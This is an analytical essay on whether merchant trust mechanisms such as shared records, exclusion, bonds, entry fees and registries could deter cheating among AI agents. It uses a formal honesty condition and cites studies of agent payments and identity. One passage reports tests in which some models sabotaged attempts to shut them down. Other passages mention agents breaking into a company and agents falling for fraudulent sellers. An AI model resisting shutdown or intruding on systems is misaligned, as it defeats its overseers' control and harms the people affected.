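# Which historical mechanisms of merchant trust could work among AI agents

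## Why strangers need a reason to trust each other in trade

Merchants traded with strangers long before they could count on courts to enforce their bargains. They kept records of who had cheated, shut cheats out of their markets, held a whole community liable for what one member did, paid through people both sides trusted, and took their disputes to private judges. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, a survey for economists, Hadfield and Koh (2025) write that private record-keeping and clubs that could exclude people played a significant part in the growth of European trade in the Middle Ages, known as the commercial revolution, before any regulatory state existed.

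AI agents now face a similar problem. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to take actions, including buying, selling and hiring, with little step-by-step human direction. Some agents already pay sellers about whom they know little more than a network address, often in sums of a few cents, too small to justify going to court. The merchants' arrangements might help, but each worked because a trader had something to lose, and it is not clear that an agent does.

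In almost every trade, one side pays or delivers before the other. A merchant ships cloth to a distant port and waits for the money, or pays in advance and waits for the cloth. The other side then holds both the goods and the money for a while, and keeping both is more profitable unless doing so has later consequences. Traders who foresee this will refuse to go first, so a trade that would have benefited both sides never happens.

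When agents buy from machines, the buyer usually pays first. Software can pay for a single web request through a protocol called x402. *A402* (2026), which proposes a safer design, reports that the firms relaying these payments broadcast them without checking that the seller has done the work. *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) gave 12 models a wallet, a budget and 80 purchasing tasks, with real payments but simulated sellers, some of them dishonest. Nine of the 12 models fell for a trap at least once. When a seller demanded a second payment for data that the agent had already bought, the agents paid in 52 of 108 cases. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine of these demands it received, while Claude Sonnet 5.5, from the same company, paid all nine. GPT-6 Astra did not fall for any trap in 127 encounters.

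Each model attempted each task only once, so the ranking is rough, but a careful buyer can clearly stop some frauds by checking receipts and list prices. Those checks don't help against a seller who takes the money and sends nothing, or who sends data that turns out to be false only weeks later. In those cases, the buyer depends on the seller having a reason to be honest.

### The honesty condition

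Suppose a trader expects to make many trades, one after another, and now has a chance to cheat. Five quantities matter:

- *h* is the profit from one honest trade.
- *g* is the extra gain from cheating once, on top of *h*.
- *d* is the chance of detection, meaning the chance that the fraud becomes known to the people with whom the trader would deal next.
- *w* is the profit per trade that the cheat can still earn after that, perhaps from customers who do not care or by returning under a new name. It is the cheat's re-entry value.
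- *D* is the discount factor, the worth today of one unit of profit on the next trade. It lies between 0 and 1, because the next trade comes later and may not come at all.

From the next trade onwards, an honest trader's future is worth *D* × *h* + *D*² × *h* and so on, which adds up to *D* × *h* / (1 − *D*). The future of a cheat whom others have found out is worth *D* × *w* / (1 − *D*). Cheating puts the difference between the two at risk, and the trader loses it with probability *d*. Honesty therefore pays when

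*g* ≤ *d* × *D* × (*h* − *w*) / (1 − *D*)

This inequality is the honesty condition. It also covers a trader who plans to cheat at every trade until someone notices, because that plan has the same break-even point.

If *h* = 1, *g* = 10 and *D* = 0.95, one fraud brings in as much extra as ten honest trades earn, and *D* / (1 − *D*) is 19. If the discount reflects only a 5% risk that any given trade is the last, 19 is the number of further trades the trader can expect.

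| Situation | *d* | *w* | Right-hand side | Better course when *g* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every fraud comes to light and ends the cheat's trade | 1 | 0 | 19 | Honesty |
| Every fraud comes to light, but the cheat still earns 0.8 per trade | 1 | 0.8 | 3.8 | Cheating |
| Half of all frauds come to light and end the cheat's trade | 0.5 | 0 | 9.5 | Cheating |

In the second row, fraud is profitable even though detection is perfect, because the cheat loses only a fifth of each later profit. With perfect detection, honesty is more profitable only if *w* is below about 0.47. If *w* is zero, honesty is more profitable only if *d* is above about 0.53.

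The condition also requires *h* to be well above zero. Where competition has pushed the profit on an honest trade down to almost nothing, other traders have almost nothing to take away from a cheat, however good they are at spotting fraud. Trading must also have no known end. If a trader knows that this trade is the last one, *D* is zero and only *g* affects the decision.

A less obvious requirement is that someone compares these sums and acts on the result. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which language models chose much as a textbook economic agent would, but also work disputing whether the models have stable preferences. They think that developers build agents to optimise, but that nobody can be sure what a given agent is optimising. It is safer to apply the condition to the people who deploy an agent and collect what it earns, because this assumes the least about the software. However,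 it leaves out agents that cheat by mistake or in pursuit of a goal nobody meant to give them.

### Five mechanisms and the terms they change

Shared records are accounts of past conduct that a trader can consult before dealing with someone new. They raise *d* because they carry news of a fraud from the victim to the cheat's next customer. Exclusion means that traders in a group refuse to deal with a known cheat, even if the cheat never harmed them, which lowers *w*. Each mechanism has little effect without the other, because *w* stays close to *h* if everyone reads the record but keeps trading with the cheat, and a group without records does not know whom to exclude.

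Collective punishment penalizes members of a group for what one member did, for example by seizing one merchant's goods for a fellow townsman's debt. It lowers *w*, possibly below zero, because neighbours or relatives who have lost money or goods over a fraud will want the person who committed it to repay them. It can also raise *d* by giving the group a reason to watch its members.

When a buyer pays through an intermediary, the intermediary holds the money until the goods arrive. This lowers *g*, because the seller cannot take the money without delivering the goods. If this cut *g* from 10 to 3, honesty would be more profitable than cheating even in the second row of the table, where the cheat keeps most of the later business.

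Arbitration is judgment by a private person or panel whose decisions traders accept. It raises *d* when buyer and seller tell different stories, since suspicion does little harm to a cheat if nobody can establish what happened. An order to repay also reduces *g*. Arbitration helps honest traders too, because a trader who fears false accusations cannot count on earning *h* for long.

None of the five mechanisms works mainly by changing *D*, which depends on how soon the next trade comes and how long a trader expects to stay in business.

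### What agents buy and sell

The agents most people have encountered do the shopping for a customer the store can identify. They find the product, fill the cart and enter the customer's address and payment details. *Agentic BFCM* (2026), a running count by the fraud-prevention company Forter across the merchants it serves, reports that agents' orders in the days around Black Friday reached 197 times their level in the 2025 peak season. Agents' orders averaged $218, against $98 for direct purchases. Meta's Muse, which had appeared in September, accounted for 53% of agents' orders in the last full week of November.

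The base was tiny, though. *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026) put the agents' share at about one order in 6,150. Far more people used AI to choose a product than to buy it. Amazon also blocks outside agents, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026), and other retailers set different limits on them.

This kind of shopping creates few new problems of trust. The shop and the customer know each other's names, and both can turn to card companies and courts if something goes wrong. If the agent orders the wrong shoes, the shop can still bill the customer, and the customer can complain to the shop.

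Agents also buy inputs for their work, often from sellers their users have never dealt with. FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026) reports figures from Chainalysis, a company that analyses blockchains, the public ledgers on which these payments settle. By September 2026 agents and other software had made more than 165 million payments through x402, worth over $50 million in total, and 87% of payments were for ten cents or less. The largest category was access to AI models, where an answer to a question might cost two cents and a piece of code eight cents. Data and search services came next.

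These totals reflect much less real trade than they seem to. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) traced 136.7 million x402 payments, worth $44.1 million in total, over 280 days to June 2026 on Base, the main ledger for such payments. About 21% of the payments were fictitious, because a wallet paid itself or the money went round a closed loop, and another 64% stayed within groups of wallets with linked funding. Three wallets paid themselves about 27 million times, almost entirely during a single campaign in November 2025. Such payments cost whoever makes them almost nothing, because the firms that relay them cover the network fees.

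For the trade that remains, Ling and colleagues could give only bounds. At least $187,861 reached a service with a public listing, and at most $20.3 million was not provably manufactured. That range is too wide to support any claim about growth. The pattern of payments is more informative. Each large seller has its own cluster of buyers, the clusters barely overlap, and almost no money flows from sellers back to buyers. A market in which agents deal with many different partners would look very different. There are also few sellers. More than 25,000 advertised services led back to 811 recipients, of whom 249 had ever earned $10 or more.

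Agents that hire other agents are the closest parallel to merchants in a foreign port. In June 2026, the cryptocurrency exchange OKX announced a marketplace where agents hire one another and settle the payment themselves (PYMNTS, *OKX Launches Marketplace for AI Agents to Do Business*, 2026). Agents can also look for partners in open registries. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), Xiong, Li and colleagues examined one that runs on three blockchains and had more than 170,000 registrations by mid-May 2026. Only 3%, 4% and 15% of the entries on the three chains had a valid registration file and at least one live service. On Ethereum, nearly half of the registrations came from bulk transactions, the largest of which created 182 identities at once.

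So open trade among unknown agents is still small, and much of what looks like it is something else. But this is the kind of trade that matters for the merchants' mechanisms, because each side may not know who is behind the other.

### Who stands behind an agent

The principal is the person or organisation that an agent acts for, and who can own assets and be sued. Either side of a sale can have one. *The Coasean Singularity?*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, applies the word both to a consumer who uses an assistant to shop and to a business that uses an agent to deal with its customers.

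The developer is the company that trained the model the agent runs on. Another company often sells the agent. Shahidi and colleagues contrast Anthropic and OpenAI, which build their own models, with firms such as Harvey and Sierra, which adapt other companies' models to particular uses.

An instance is one running copy of a model, with its own instructions and memory. Two instances of the same model can be the buyer and seller in one sale, working for principals who have never heard of each other. A single principal can also run thousands of instances at once.

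When a merchant cheated, he kept the gain himself, and he was the one others later refused to serve. When an instance of an agent cheats, its principal collects *g*, and the loss of future business, *h* − *w*, falls on whichever name the other traders remember, if any. Hadfield and Koh point out that agents still lack the systems of identity and registration that courts and credit agencies rely on for people and firms.

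Whether a mechanism can work among agents then depends on the answers to four questions. What did a trader lose by cheating? Which human feature, such as a fixed name, a family or a standing among peers, made that loss real? Do agents, or the principals and developers behind them, have that feature or a workable substitute? And does the substitute still work when anyone can copy an agent at almost no cost, when agents can complete thousands of trades before the first complaint arrives, and when neither side can see what the other is running?

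## Who bears the loss when an identity can be copied or discarded

When traders refuse to deal with a cheat, they refuse to deal with a name. This hurts the cheat only if each trader has just one name and cannot drop it after a fraud, and if whoever decides whether to cheat bears the losses tied to that name.

A merchant could give a false name in a port where nobody knew him, but because he had only one body, he could not work in two ports on the same day, and he himself went hungry if nobody would trade with him. In software, a lasting name, a single identity and exposure to loss can exist separately. A program can keep one name for years while also using a thousand others, or it can have a single permanent name while its losses fall on somebody who had no say in what it did.

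People also needed more than their bodies to identify them once they traded with strangers. Hadfield and Koh describe legal identity as something people built as trade and cities grew. In the 4th century BCE, the Qin dynasty in China imposed surnames to make it easier to collect taxes and conscript people for labour and war. Athens recognised a man as a citizen only after he was registered in his father's village unit, and only citizens could own land or ask a court to enforce a contract. Today a firm must register with a state before it can sue or be sued in that state's courts, which makes both sides more willing to sign a contract. Agents have no such system, but this history suggests that somebody could build one. The hard part is deciding what to register, because a surname belonged to a body that nobody could copy, and an agent has no such body.

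### Five things a name could belong to

A trading partner could attach an agent's record to the model, the instance, the principal, the developer or an account. On open networks, the account is usually a cryptographic key, a secret number its holder uses to sign messages and payments. Anyone can check the signature without learning the number.

| Bearer of the record | One per trader? | Does it last? | Does whoever decides to cheat feel the loss? |
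|---|---|---|---|
| Model | No, unrelated principals share it | Until the developer retires it | Barely, because all its users share the loss |
| Instance | No, a principal can run thousands | Often only for one task | Unclear |
| Account or key | No, a holder can make more | As long as the holder wants | Only if the holder values that key |
| Principal | Mostly, though a person can set up companies | Yes | Yes, if the principal controls the agent |
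| Developer | Yes | Yes | No, unless it also runs the agent |

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), a proposal for identifying agents, calls a model's digital fingerprint a partial identifier because it cannot distinguish between agents that run the same release. A buyer who blacklists a model therefore punishes thousands of honest users along with one cheat. In the test by Chen and colleagues, two models from the same company reacted in opposite ways to the same fraud, so knowing the model still helps a trading partner predict an agent's mistakes.

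Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *IDs for AI Systems* that identification should start with the instance. Two instances of one model can behave differently if they have different instructions or if an attacker has hijacked one of them. Existing identifiers are inadequate because a user account covers everything its user runs, and the access token that an agent presents to a hotel booking service does not identify it anywhere else. The proposed ID combines a unique string with information about the instance, such as earlier incidents, the instance that created it and any instances it created. An investigator could follow these links from an agent that sent a fraudulent message back to the one that started the campaign.

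That helps much more with tracing than with punishment. By this definition, an instance is roughly one chat session, and a user creates a new instance just by asking a chatbot to redo its answer. Withholding future business can't punish an instance that will soon be gone.

It is also unclear whether an instance treats a loss to its copies as its own. In the law article *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) cite tests that Palisade Research ran in 2025, in which some models sabotaged attempts to shut them down. They did so more often when the prompt said that the computer held the only copy. Arbel and colleagues infer that at least some models care about their copies. But the models might have reacted to the more dramatic prompt, and the models tested are now well out of date.

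Principals are the obvious parties to bear the loss because they continue to exist, own assets and collect the gains. A human agent can also be liable. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of an agent who has permission to spend $100 on sending a document and spends $150. If that went beyond the agent's authority, the agent owes the extra $50. Software cannot owe anything, so the $50 has to come from the principal, the developer or the seller.

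A developer also has money and a reputation to protect, and it can change how every instance of its model behaves. After agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, investigators eventually traced them to OpenAI (Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu 2026). In an ordinary sale, however, the developer neither chooses to cheat nor keeps the proceeds. Penalties on developers can reduce errors that all instances of a model share, but they do little to stop a principal from telling an agent to defraud its customers.

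### Three hard cases

If a principal runs a thousand copies of an agent under one key, everyone else sees one trader. A fraud by any copy damages the business of all of them, so the principal has good reason to prevent fraud, and nobody outside needs to count the copies. Arbel and colleagues suggest that whoever holds the main key give each copy a signed permission with limits, so that one may look at network settings while another may spend up to $100. The arrangement is weakest when the number of copies jumps. A principal that normally runs one copy could start a thousand for an afternoon, let all of them cheat, and still lose only one identity.

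One copy of an agent can lose its reason to be honest by trading under as few as ten keys. In the earlier example, a trader who was sure to be caught would gain the worth of ten honest trades by cheating but lose future business worth 19, so honesty was more profitable. If the trader splits the same business evenly among ten keys, it risks future business worth only 1.9 trades when it cheats under one of them. It loses none of that business if the customers move to one of its other nine keys.

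In the third case, a principal replaces the model and keeps the account name. Arbel and colleagues compare this to the Ship of Theseus, which is replaced plank by plank, and ask when the old agent stops existing. The change hardly affects deterrence, since the same principal still loses the same business after a fraud. It matters much more for prediction, because the record describes how the old software behaved, and a trading partner who cannot see the change will still rely on the record. If the principal sells the key to somebody else, the record no longer describes the owner either.

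### Whitewashing and Sybil identities

Names that are easy to create cause two problems. Whitewashing means dropping a name with a bad record and starting again under a new one. It raises *w*, the profit a cheat can still earn after others discover the cheating. Sybil identities are many names that one party secretly runs at the same time. They mostly lower *d*, the chance of detection, because fake customers can praise a cheat and bury real customers' complaints.

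A market that allowed each principal only one name at a time, but let principals change names freely, would have whitewashing but no Sybil identities. A market with Sybil identities but no whitewashing is harder to imagine, since anyone with spare names can also abandon one.

*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models the choice a cheat faces after a fraud. It can keep its old name, with a worse rating but a long history, or take a new one with almost no history. In the model, customers send little business to a trader without a history, so starting again can be expensive even if creating the name is free. Taking a new name is the heavier punishment, because the cheat loses both its rating and the evidence behind it.

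This makes whitewashing look less attractive, but the model covers only one name at a time. A principal with Sybil identities can build up a spare name's history in advance and switch to it on the day of the fraud, which removes most of the delay in winning customers back.

Sybil identities are very hard to stop by technical means alone. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur asked how a computer on a network could tell whether two strangers were different parties. Without a trusted authority, it can either test them itself or rely on what others tell it.

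A direct test of whether two names belong to different parties has to demand something that two parties can do and one cannot, such as solving two hard puzzles in the time a single machine needs to solve one. This limits the number of names a party can hold according to its resources. A party with 50 times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can pass as 50 participants, because the test must be easy enough for the weakest to pass. The tests must also all happen at once, because otherwise the same machine can take them one after another and collect as many names as it likes.

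Requiring existing members to vouch for newcomers does not stop an attacker from acquiring many names. If a newcomer needs 50 members to vouch for it, an attacker with 50 accepted names can use them to vouch for any number of new ones. Even an attacker with a single weak machine can get more than one name accepted if the members do not coordinate their tests. In a network of 1,000 honest members, it can present a different name to each group of 50 and end up with 20 names.

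Douceur concluded that a large network cannot prevent Sybil identities without some central authority, except under conditions that no such network meets in practice. Some systems that seemed to have no such authority identified their members by internet address, and so relied on the body that allocates those addresses.

Agent markets are further from meeting the conditions than most networks. One company can rent as much computing power as thousands of small sellers, and bulk registration is already common in the Ethereum registry that Xiong and colleagues examined. The remaining options are to have an authority check who is behind each name, or to require some scarce resource for each name, such as money for an entry fee. The second option does not stop anyone from holding several names, but every name uses up some of the resource.

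An open registry of agents may not be such an authority, even if it looks like one. Gatta and colleagues distinguish protocol identity, a lasting entry in a technical system, from economic identity, which leads to somebody who will bear the consequences. ERC-8004, a standard for agent registries on Ethereum and similar blockchains, supplies only protocol identity. Each agent gets a token that records which blockchain address controls it, and the token stays on the ledger whatever the agent does. Nobody has to check who is behind the address, and that person can abandon the token and register another.

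### Who should bear the sanction

One proposal is to register every agent to a person or company that is legally responsible for everything it does. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) calls the technical part of this proposal "identity binding". It means confirming who somebody is and linking that identity to an agent or its actions, as a number plate links a car to a driver. The link does not have to be public.

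Hadfield and colleagues describe a design like this from a workshop in August 2026. A registry would hold the principal's name, and trading partners would see only a pseudonym but could ask the registry for more information when the stakes were higher. The registry would have to track agents that people copy, split or merge, and work for agents that last 20 milliseconds as well as those that last 20 years.

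Registration ensures that each agent can be traced to a principal, but it does not limit a principal to one agent. A cheat could openly register a hundred pseudonyms, so trading partners also need a way to find out when two pseudonyms belong to the same principal. The workshop's design uses "pairwise" pseudonyms, which in existing login systems means a different pseudonym for each website. If agents' pseudonyms work the same way, two victims of one principal cannot discover the connection by comparing the pseudonyms they dealt with, and only the registry can link the frauds.

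Hadfield and Koh raise the different objection that few legal systems hold people liable for acts they could not foresee or prevent. Even strict product liability, under which a manufacturer pays without having been careless, has exceptions for unforeseeable misuse. The rules for human agents also limit a principal's liability to acts within the authority the agent had or appeared to have. An instruction such as "go make $1 million" barely defines what an AI agent may do, and users may have no reliable way to restrict the agent. Hadfield and Koh think AI agents may require new liability rules.

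This objection is stronger against court-ordered damages than against the sanctions merchants used. To stop buying from a company whose agents cheat, traders only need to know which company it is. They do not have to prove that the company could have foreseen the cheating.

The other option Hadfield and Koh discuss is to make the agent a legal person that could sue and be sued, as a corporation can. It would need assets in its own name that a court could seize. Arbel and colleagues develop this idea into the "A-corp", a company that people own and AI systems run. They distinguish thin identity, which links an act to a responsible human, from thick identity, which identifies the agent whose goals a penalty would frustrate. They think thin identity is not enough because a principal may be bankrupt, abroad or unable to supervise every decision.

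The twins Anna and Betty illustrate thick identity. If Anna always takes the blame for what Betty does, and Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna has no effect on Betty. If each twin is as happy with the other's success as with her own, Anna will confess to Betty's frauds and hand Betty her own savings before anyone can seize them, so a penalty has to fall on both. Copies of a model could be in either position, and an outsider cannot easily tell which.

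The A-corp avoids this problem by attaching losses to a pool of money. Whatever an AI system's goals are, it needs money to pay for computing power. The systems that run an A-corp therefore have a reason to protect its funds and to keep its main key away from copies that might spend the money on something else. If they misjudge this, the A-corp runs out of money and disappears. This prediction is theoretical and assumes that the agents plan ahead well enough to care about their funds.

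A-corps would also have limited liability, so an owner would normally lose only what was in the company. If the company holds very little, the owner can cheat, let it fail and found another. Courts could still make owners pay when a company had too little capital or served as a cover for fraud. Arbel and colleagues add that the costs of registration and capital would discourage people from creating large numbers of A-corps, and that AT&T has not split itself into millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. Their argument is reasonable for honest firms, which have little use for a million subsidiaries, but whether the costs would deter a cheat depends on how high they are.

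Hadfield and colleagues also worry that principals could use legal persons to escape liability, and they doubt that accountability requires personhood. Lawmakers are considering personhood for AI anyway. President Javier Milei has proposed a law granting it in Argentina, and legislators in Delaware introduced a bill for an "Artificial Intelligence Company" in July 2026.

*Agents, Inc* (Werbach, 2026) proposes a registry with three levels. Basic registration gives an agent a unique identifier. Standard registration creates a new kind of legal entity and offers legal protections that should attract principals who would otherwise stay away. Full registration also requires a bond and a contract that settles in advance how to resolve disputes. Werbach expects the registry to give insurers the information they need to cover agents, after which the system could sustain itself without a government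 mandate.

Arbel and colleagues are less hopeful about voluntary registration, because some buyers prefer not to know whom they are dealing with and others will not pay for the checks. Their proposal would eventually require agents to register and businesses to verify the registration. Werbach's basic level also shows that registration alone does not deter cheating, since the identifier must lead to someone with something to lose.

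*The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) rejects the idea that agents should depend on a human sponsor. On this view, nobody can shame, imprison or meaningfully fine an agent, so it can be held to account only through its cryptographic identity. Agents would create their own keys and start trading at once. Programs would hold each payment until the work was done, and signed reports of misconduct would remain on a public ledger.

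Holding the payment could work between strangers because it reduces what a cheat can take, whoever the cheat is. The signed reports, however, attach to a key that the agent made for itself and can easily replace, which is the situation Douceur described.

### What "Know Your Agent" schemes connect

Know Your Customer rules require banks to check who their customers are. Identity and payment companies now promote a counterpart for agents. PYMNTS's *Why It’s Time to Know Your Agent* (2026) lists four tasks for it: establish who and what an agent is, confirm what it may do, keep it accountable for each action and monitor its behaviour. The US standards agency NIST started work on standards for agents in February 2026, but according to PYMNTS, the infrastructure for these tasks did not yet exist at scale in June.

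The payment industry's schemes are narrower than that list. Andrew Shikiar, who heads the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards, sets out their aims in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026). A merchant or bank should be able to confirm which agent is placing an order, who authorised it and what limits that person set. The person should be able to withdraw permission at any time. Shikiar names Google's Agent Payments Protocol and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent as contributions to such standards.

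These schemes would link a payment to a customer's consent. That protects a shop against a customer who later denies placing an order, and it protects the customer against an agent that overspends. The schemes' stated aims concern the buyer rather than the seller, and don't include recording how the agent behaved in earlier trades. Sellers are less of a worry in card payments, because card networks require merchants to be screened before they can accept cards, but a buyer who pays through x402 may know only the seller's key.

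## Costly entry and forfeitable bonds

A cheat who can easily get a new name has little reason to protect the old one. Merchants made names harder to replace by making trades harder to enter. In many European towns, a young man trained for years under an established master, paid dues to join a guild, and found sureties, people who promised to pay if he defaulted. If he cheated and had to start again elsewhere, he faced similar requirements.

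Newcomers to a guild never get back their dues or the time they serve as apprentices. A bond is money that a trader posts in advance, gets back on leaving honestly, and forfeits for misconduct. A surety's promise works like a bond that someone else posts.

In the earlier example, with *h* = 1, *g* = 10, *D* = 0.95 and *w* = 0.8, a cheat whom others are sure to discover gains 10 and loses future business worth 3.8. A forfeitable bond of 6.2 would cancel the remaining gain. If the cheat earns the 0.8 by returning under a new name, an entry fee could also work, but it would have to be about 6.5 because the cheat pays it one trade later. Newcomers could instead work without profit for their first 11 trades.

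| Entry cost | Size needed | Cost to an honest newcomer | Extra loss for a cheat who never returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee | 6.5 | 6.5 | None |
| Time served | 11 trades without profit | 8.6 | None |
| Bond | 6.2 | Only the cost of tying up 6.2 | 6.2 |

A bond is the cheapest of these for honest traders and the only one that penalizes a cheat who leaves for good. It works even on a trader's last trade, when there is no future business to lose, but it then has to be at least 10. If only half of all frauds are detected, the required bond rises from 6.2 to 16.2.

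### What apprenticeship contributed

The Maghribi traders were Jewish merchants who worked along the North African coast and beyond between the 10th and 13th centuries. A trader often sent his son to a fellow trader, who supported the boy in return for unpaid work. The mentor watched him closely and gradually let him deal with other traders. The apprenticeship could take more than a decade, and the group permanently excluded apprentices who proved disloyal or incompetent.

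*Analysing the Apprenticeship System in the Maghribi Traders Coalition* (Frantz, Purvis and colleagues, 2014) simulated 400 traders, 40% of whom were cheats. In one version, newcomers could trade at once with anyone who accepted them. In the other, newcomers traded only with a mentor for five to ten years, and a mentor who caught his apprentice cheating warned his own partners. Apprenticeship reduced the number of cheats with ties to honest traders by about 13% on average.

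Apprenticeship left about 6% more cheats with such ties when established traders accepted newcomers of any standing, and up to 26% more when each trader could also watch a large share of the others. Newcomers in those settings met many traders straight away, and somebody soon caught the cheats among them. Apprenticeship was more useful when people traded less often and so had fewer chances to observe each other.

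Dishonest participants in the simulation cheated at a fixed rate, regardless of what they stood to lose. The simulation therefore measures how well apprenticeship filtered out dishonest newcomers, but not whether the years of service deterred cheating. It also assumes that mentors could always find out how their apprentices behaved, so part of the benefit it shows comes from that assumption.

Time served would deter agents much less than it deterred people, who could serve only one apprenticeship at a time and had living expenses throughout. A program can wait for months at almost no cost, a principal can put a hundred keys through probation at once, and 11 trades without profit may take a few seconds.

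The mentor's role is easier to copy. In the simulation, one trader took the risk of dealing with an unknown newcomer and spared everyone else that risk. He received free labour in return if the newcomer was honest. A company could do the same for a new agent by giving it small jobs, checking the results and vouching for it later.

*Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) reaches a similar design for researchers' accounts. Its simplest scoring rule ranked an inactive newcomer at the 89th percentile, above a strong established researcher at the 75th. A corrected rule fixed the ranking but did not stop whitewashing. The design therefore requires newcomers to serve a period of probation and to have members vouch for them and accept liability for them.

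### Why newcomers pay when names are free

Many marketplaces would prefer to admit newcomers without fees or probation. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, asked how much cooperation is possible if anyone can take a new name for free. In their model, members of a large population meet in random pairs each round, after which newcomers replace a fixed fraction of them.

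In each pair, both players earn 1 if both are honest and 0 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater earns 2 and the victim loses 1. Everyone can see every name's full record, but a cheater who returns under a new name looks the same as a real newcomer.

If names are fixed, a simple rule keeps players honest. Players cheat anyone who broke the rule in the previous round and deal honestly with everyone else. A player who breaks the rule by cheating gains an extra 1 in that round and loses 2 in the next.

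This rule fails when names are free because a cheat can come back as a newcomer, whom everyone treats well. Players could instead deter cheating by agreeing to end all cooperation after any fraud, but then one malicious player or one accidental error would end it for everybody. Ending cooperation for a limited time doesn't help either, since somebody in a large population makes a mistake in almost every round.

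A rule that does work is to make newcomers pay dues. A newcomer who meets a veteran must be honest, but the veteran may cheat. Newcomers become veterans after one round. Anyone who cheats and takes a new name becomes a newcomer again, which lowers their payoff by 2 if they meet a veteran who cheats. Cheating gains only 1, so when few players leave each round, veterans need to cheat newcomers only about half the time.

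In practice, the dues imposed on newcomers were usually milder. eBay sellers might wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear but send goods to established buyers at once. People who traded Magic: The Gathering cards online expected the trader without a reputation to send cards first.

Dues are wasteful as well as unfair, because when one side cheats, the pair earns a total of 1 instead of 2. If 10% of players leave after each round, the average player stays for ten rounds and earns about 9.5 instead of 10.

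That loss is small, but Friedman and Resnick proved that no other stable arrangement does noticeably better in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes. Newcomers must expect to earn sufficiently less than veterans, or veterans would cheat and return as newcomers. The least wasteful way to create this gap is to let veterans take from newcomers, because the veterans gain part of what the newcomers lose. Starting newcomers on tiny trades wastes more because nobody receives the profits they miss.

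Punishing newcomers only after rounds in which somebody cheated could work in a small group. In a large one, a single fraud hardly changes the total number of frauds, so each cheat can ignore its effect on how people treat newcomers in the next round.

Designers of agent marketplaces face the same choice. In *Anduin* (2026), a rating system based on who has paid whom, a new seller has no rating until somebody with ties to the prospective buyer buys from it. The business it loses in the meantime is in effect its dues. *Internet 3.0* (2025) proposes a ranking that guarantees every newcomer some visibility. The guaranteed amount can be tiny, so this does not contradict Friedman and Resnick's result. But if newcomers received nearly as much business as established agents, cheats could change their names and lose little business.

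### Entry fees and one name per person

Friedman and Resnick found that an entry fee could remove the need to mistreat newcomers, at least if everyone valued money equally. Problems arise when some players are rich. The fee wastes nothing, because someone else receives the money.

In one example, a unit of money matters 100 times as much to a poor player as to a rich one. If 10% of players leave each round, a lifetime of honest play is worth 10, so poor players will not pay a fee above 10. To a rich player, a fee of 10 feels like 0.1, far less than the gain of 1 from cheating. A fee high enough to keep rich players honest therefore shuts out poor ones.

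Their preferred solution was an identifier that each person can receive only once in a given market, so a cheat can't get another one. Players may still use ordinary names, but others will distrust those names, so honest players choose the special identifier.

The issuer has to know who applies, but it doesn't need to know which pseudonym each applicant uses. A method called a blind signature keeps the pseudonym hidden from the issuer. Friedman and Resnick compare it to signing an envelope lined with carbon paper. The applicant seals a new pseudonym inside, and the issuer checks who sent the envelope and signs the outside, which copies the signature onto the paper inside. The applicant can then show other traders a signed pseudonym that the issuer has never seen.

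For agents, the issuer would give each principal one identifier per market. Two victims of the same principal in a market would then see the same identifier, which would fix a weakness in the registry that Hadfield and colleagues describe. The issuer would still have to detect principals who apply through several companies or borrow other people's identities.

Somebody also has to decide how broad a market each identifier covers. If an identifier covers every online auction, people can recognize a cheat in more places than if it covers only one kind of goods. But outsiders can also connect activities that an honest person might want to keep separate.

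### What a bond costs an honest newcomer

Where nobody can issue such identifiers, a bond is the obvious substitute because an honest trader gets it back. But a bond of 6.2 requires a newcomer to set aside more than six trades' profit before its first trade.

Equally honest traders can pay very different amounts to post the same bond, because its continuing cost depends on what else they could do with the money or what a lender charges for it. For a rich firm whose capital costs 0.1% per trade, the bond costs about 0.006 per trade. A poor entrant who has to borrow at 5% per trade pays 0.31, nearly a third of the profit on each trade, and at 16% the bond takes all of the profit.

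An expensive bond can also weaken the reason to be honest. Suppose a cheat can later earn the 0.8 from customers who do not ask for a bond. The cheat then avoids the cost of locking up money, which an honest trader keeps paying. If capital costs 2% per trade, the bond has to rise from 6.2 to 10 to deter cheating. Above about 5%, raising the bond no longer helps, because each added unit costs an honest trader more over time than a cheat loses by forfeiting it.

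Xu points out that a new agent has no assets and so could not get credit if lenders required collateral. He proposes that agents stake their reputation instead, so that defaulting lowers their score. This does not help a newcomer, who has no reputation either. It also adds little to the honesty condition, which already counts the business a cheat loses when it loses its good name.

Sureties were a better solution for poor merchants. A rich merchant who knew a poor one could guarantee his obligations, which gave the rich merchant a reason to monitor him. In *Quantifying Trust* (2026), an underwriter has this role for AI agents. It reviews a job, approves or rejects it, sets a premium and may ask the agent for collateral. If the agent refuses to post collateral, the case goes back to the person who requested the job. That person also pays the premium, so a careful agent benefits only if customers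 notice that its jobs are cheaper to insure.

Insurers would need to price agents individually for this to work. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), most of the risk from agents still falls under existing cyber, professional liability and general liability policies, and insurers have not priced it. A company with careless agents then pays no more than one with careful agents.

Designers of staking systems have not settled how to keep agents with little money in the market. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), which proposes an economy of agents, lists as an open problem proving that every type of agent could participate at a profit under its staking requirements.

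### Why a good reputation can make cheating more tempting

The examples so far kept *g*, the gain from cheating, fixed at 10. In practice, people entrust more money to a trader with a good reputation, so the trader can steal more. Gatta and colleagues built their model around this problem.

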